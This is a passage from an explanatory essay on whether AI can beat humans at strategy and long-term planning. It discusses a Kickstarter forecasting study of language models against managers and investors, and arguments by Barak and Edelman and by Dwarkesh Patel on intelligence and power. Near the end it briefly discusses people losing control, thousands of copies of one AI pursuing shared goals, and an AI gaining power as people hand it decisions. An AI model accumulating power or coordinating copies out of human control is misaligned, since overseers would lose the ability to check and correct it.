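So hidden information alone doesn't keep people ahead. But all these games have fixed rules that a computer can run quickly, and Sokota and colleagues' Stratego simulator handles millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues claim only that their methods make practical AI feasible where somebody can build a fast and accurate simulator. Nobody can yet simulate a market or a war as accurately as a game.

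### Business simulations and war games

A simulated business is a step towards a real one because it can include competitors, customers and delayed results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites experiments by Allen and McDonald in which language models made better decisions than people in simplified strategic simulations. But the designer of a simulation must decide in advance how customers will respond to a price cut or a new product. A model that does well has learned or guessed the designer's rules, which may not match how any real market works.

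A war game that compares a model with military experts has a further problem if nobody knows which decisions would have worked. Suppose the model makes the same choice as the experts in 80% of situations. In the other 20%, either the model or the experts could be wrong, and even where they agree, they could all be wrong. Csaszar and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work in which a model's ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. The model and the investors may have shared biases. To find out who has better judgment, researchers need to test both on decisions whose outcomes will become known.

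### Picking winners among thirty ventures

Csaszar and colleagues studied such decisions using Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards products that don't exist yet. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, and asked people and 19 language models which would raise the most. They collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and published them before the results were in. The outcomes couldn't have been in any model's training data, because all the projects started after the models' training ended.

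The forecasters saw an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project, which left out how much money the project had raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. That makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and each project's number of wins determined its rank.

Two groups of people evaluated the projects. In the first, 346 managers compared three pairs of projects each, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. The second group, whom Csaszar and colleagues call investors, consisted of three students or recent graduates of a leading business school with experience in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without computers.

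The main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. With *n* projects, each of which ends up *d* places away from its forecast rank, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

This formula also gives the typical error in a ranking of 30 projects, which is the square root of the average *d*². For a random ranking, the typical error would be about 12 places.

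| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order | Top-five money captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | under 50% |

The last column shows how much the forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers did about as well as the good models on this measure, despite their poor overall ranking. Much of this is probably due to one project, which raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total. The 25 projects outside the top five together raised about 13% as much as the top five, so any forecaster who left the biggest project out of their favourites must have scored below 75%.

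The sample is small, because all 870 comparisons depend on the outcomes of the same 30 ventures. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), though the gap between Gemini and the managers is much clearer (p = 0.001). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the best of a large group has usually had some luck. Several other models scored above 0.60, but these results aren't fully independent, because models from the same company often produced nearly the same ranking. The models did slightly worse in a second test, which used 26 new projects and had no human participants.

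Three recent business students are also a weak expert baseline. Csaszar and colleagues accept that, unlike chess in 1997, business forecasting has no recognised champion to beat. The format may have helped the models too, since GPT-5 wrote the summaries and investors can normally meet the founders and ask them questions.

Adding human judgment made the results worse. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining Gemini's ranking with another strong model's instead raised it to 0.77, a gain small enough to be chance. But a formula merged the finished rankings. A person who could discuss the projects with Gemini, and overrule it only when they had information it lacked, might do better than the formula.

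Even a perfect score would show only part of what a strategist needs. The forecasters didn't design a product, set a price or respond to a competitor, and their forecasts had no effect on the outcome. Some management scholars argue that good strategies come from new theories about what customers will want, and that nobody can find these theories in past data. Csaszar and colleagues grant that Kickstarter may not test the ability to form such theories, because its results come quickly and depend on how many ordinary buyers respond. Their experiment tested how well forecasters choose among existing options, which is still a large part of what investors and managers do.

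### Does planning further ahead help?

Barak and Edelman think a machine's advantage will shrink as plans get longer. In their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they expect AI to overtake people in many creative and technical fields, including software engineering. They call the goals in these fields short-term, because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits. The head of a company or country has long-term goals, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known.

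Barak and Edelman argue that better calculation helps most with forecasts a moderate distance into the future. Simple rules are often enough for the very near future. Further ahead, small uncertainties grow until even the best forecaster can do no better than a simple rule, much as chaos limits weather forecasts. If so, planning through long branches of moves and countermoves, which works in chess because the rules stay fixed, would depend on forecasts that nobody can make.

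They also doubt that developers could train a machine to make such plans. Suppose every step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the machine receives feedback only if it completes all the steps. It will complete a ten-step plan about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but a hundred-step plan only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company that has built a factory can't go back and try a different plan. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on many problems outside games, but mostly where software can check the answer quickly, so this difficulty remains for plans that take years.

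For their third argument, they imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against one run entirely by AI. The first company already has most of what AI is good at, so they expect an AI chief executive to give the second little or no advantage. They also doubt that a board would blindly follow a plan that an AI could justify only with an enormous tree of possible moves.

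As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 1 for economists. Yet the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to running a company, Barak and Edelman would expect company heads to come from the top 0.1%, which begins about three standard deviations above average.

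But the same figures also show that scores rise with the size of the company:

| Employees | Chief executive's average score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 to 24 | 0.4 standard deviations above average |
| 25 to 249 | 0.6 |
| 250 or more | 0.85 |

One would expect this if intelligence helps but other qualities also matter. The scores cover only differences between people, so they provide little evidence about a system that can read everything a company writes down.

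In the Kickstarter experiment, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to rank the ventures better. The test scores accounted for about a third of the variation in how well the models ranked them. This is weak evidence that better reasoning improves business judgment, because the experiment included only 19 models, many of them closely related.

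### Small advantages

Even if the future is mostly unpredictable, a company only has to predict it better than its rivals to win. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose a better moment to attack.

Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Suppose one company makes the right choice 55% of the time and its rival 50% of the time, and each choice is independent. The first company has about a 74% chance of having made more right choices after 100 decisions, and about a 99% chance after 1,000. Csaszar and colleagues make a similar point about investors, who screen many ventures and can gain a great deal from a modest improvement in each choice.

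However, this works only for decisions that come up often, and many of those will have fairly quick feedback. Barak and Edelman already expect AI to do well at such decisions, and a company with a human in charge could use the same AI to make them. The reply weakens their argument only if replacing that human with an AI chief executive would add something more.

It might, because a person can read only so much. A chief executive who read all day might get through 1,000 pages of reports, most of which other people would already have condensed. An AI could read far more of the company's records and notice patterns, such as two departments losing the same customers for related reasons. The human could ask other AI systems to look for such patterns, but would then have to read their findings and choose among them. A human who simply accepts the systems' recommendations is leaving the decisions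 to AI, and one who doesn't is still limited by how much they can read. The two sides therefore disagree about whether one decision-maker who knew much more would decide much better. The Kickstarter experiment can't settle this, because everyone received the same short summaries.

A long-term plan can also succeed without a detailed forecast. Nobody can say how much rain will fall in a particular month ten years from now, but a town with a large reservoir will cope better with most possibilities. Money, technology and allies are also useful in many different futures. A planner who accumulated them slightly faster than everyone else could end up far ahead without predicting what rivals would do.

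### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, questions whether intelligence wins contests for power. He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas, as some people define it, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, don't run the world. Patel thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go are misleading because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In politics, he argues, power comes mainly from authority and trust. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

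*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* also accepts that the most politically powerful people aren't the smartest. But it adds that charisma depends partly on mental abilities people don't usually think of as intelligence, so politicians may be smarter than they seem.

The observation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the most powerful person would rarely be the cleverest even if intelligence mattered a great deal. If power depended equally on intelligence, charm, ambition and luck, and these were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, the most powerful person in a million would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is within the top 1%, but roughly 8,000 of the million would be cleverer.

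Powerful people can also hire intelligence. A president doesn't need to understand nuclear physics, because the government employs people who do. This supports Patel's claim that authority matters, since the physicists work for the president. But it also suggests that power depends on intelligence somewhere in the organisation. A ruler whose scientists and generals were much worse than a rival's would probably not stay powerful for long.

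Patel agrees that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain's many inventors helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outwitting humanity. This should not much reassure anyone who worries about people losing control. A commenter on his essay notes that thousands of copies of one AI could pursue the same goals together, which people manage only with great effort.

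Authority and trust are harder to copy than a program, so the need for them could slow AI down until people grant them. Barak and Edelman expect boards to be cautious, while AI Impacts expects people to hand over decisions wherever a machine is clearly more competent. An AI could gain power without scheming if people gave it more decisions to make because its earlier ones were good. But success at frequent, easily checked decisions may be a poor guide to how well it would choose a ten-year strategy, which people would have little chance to check before relying on it.
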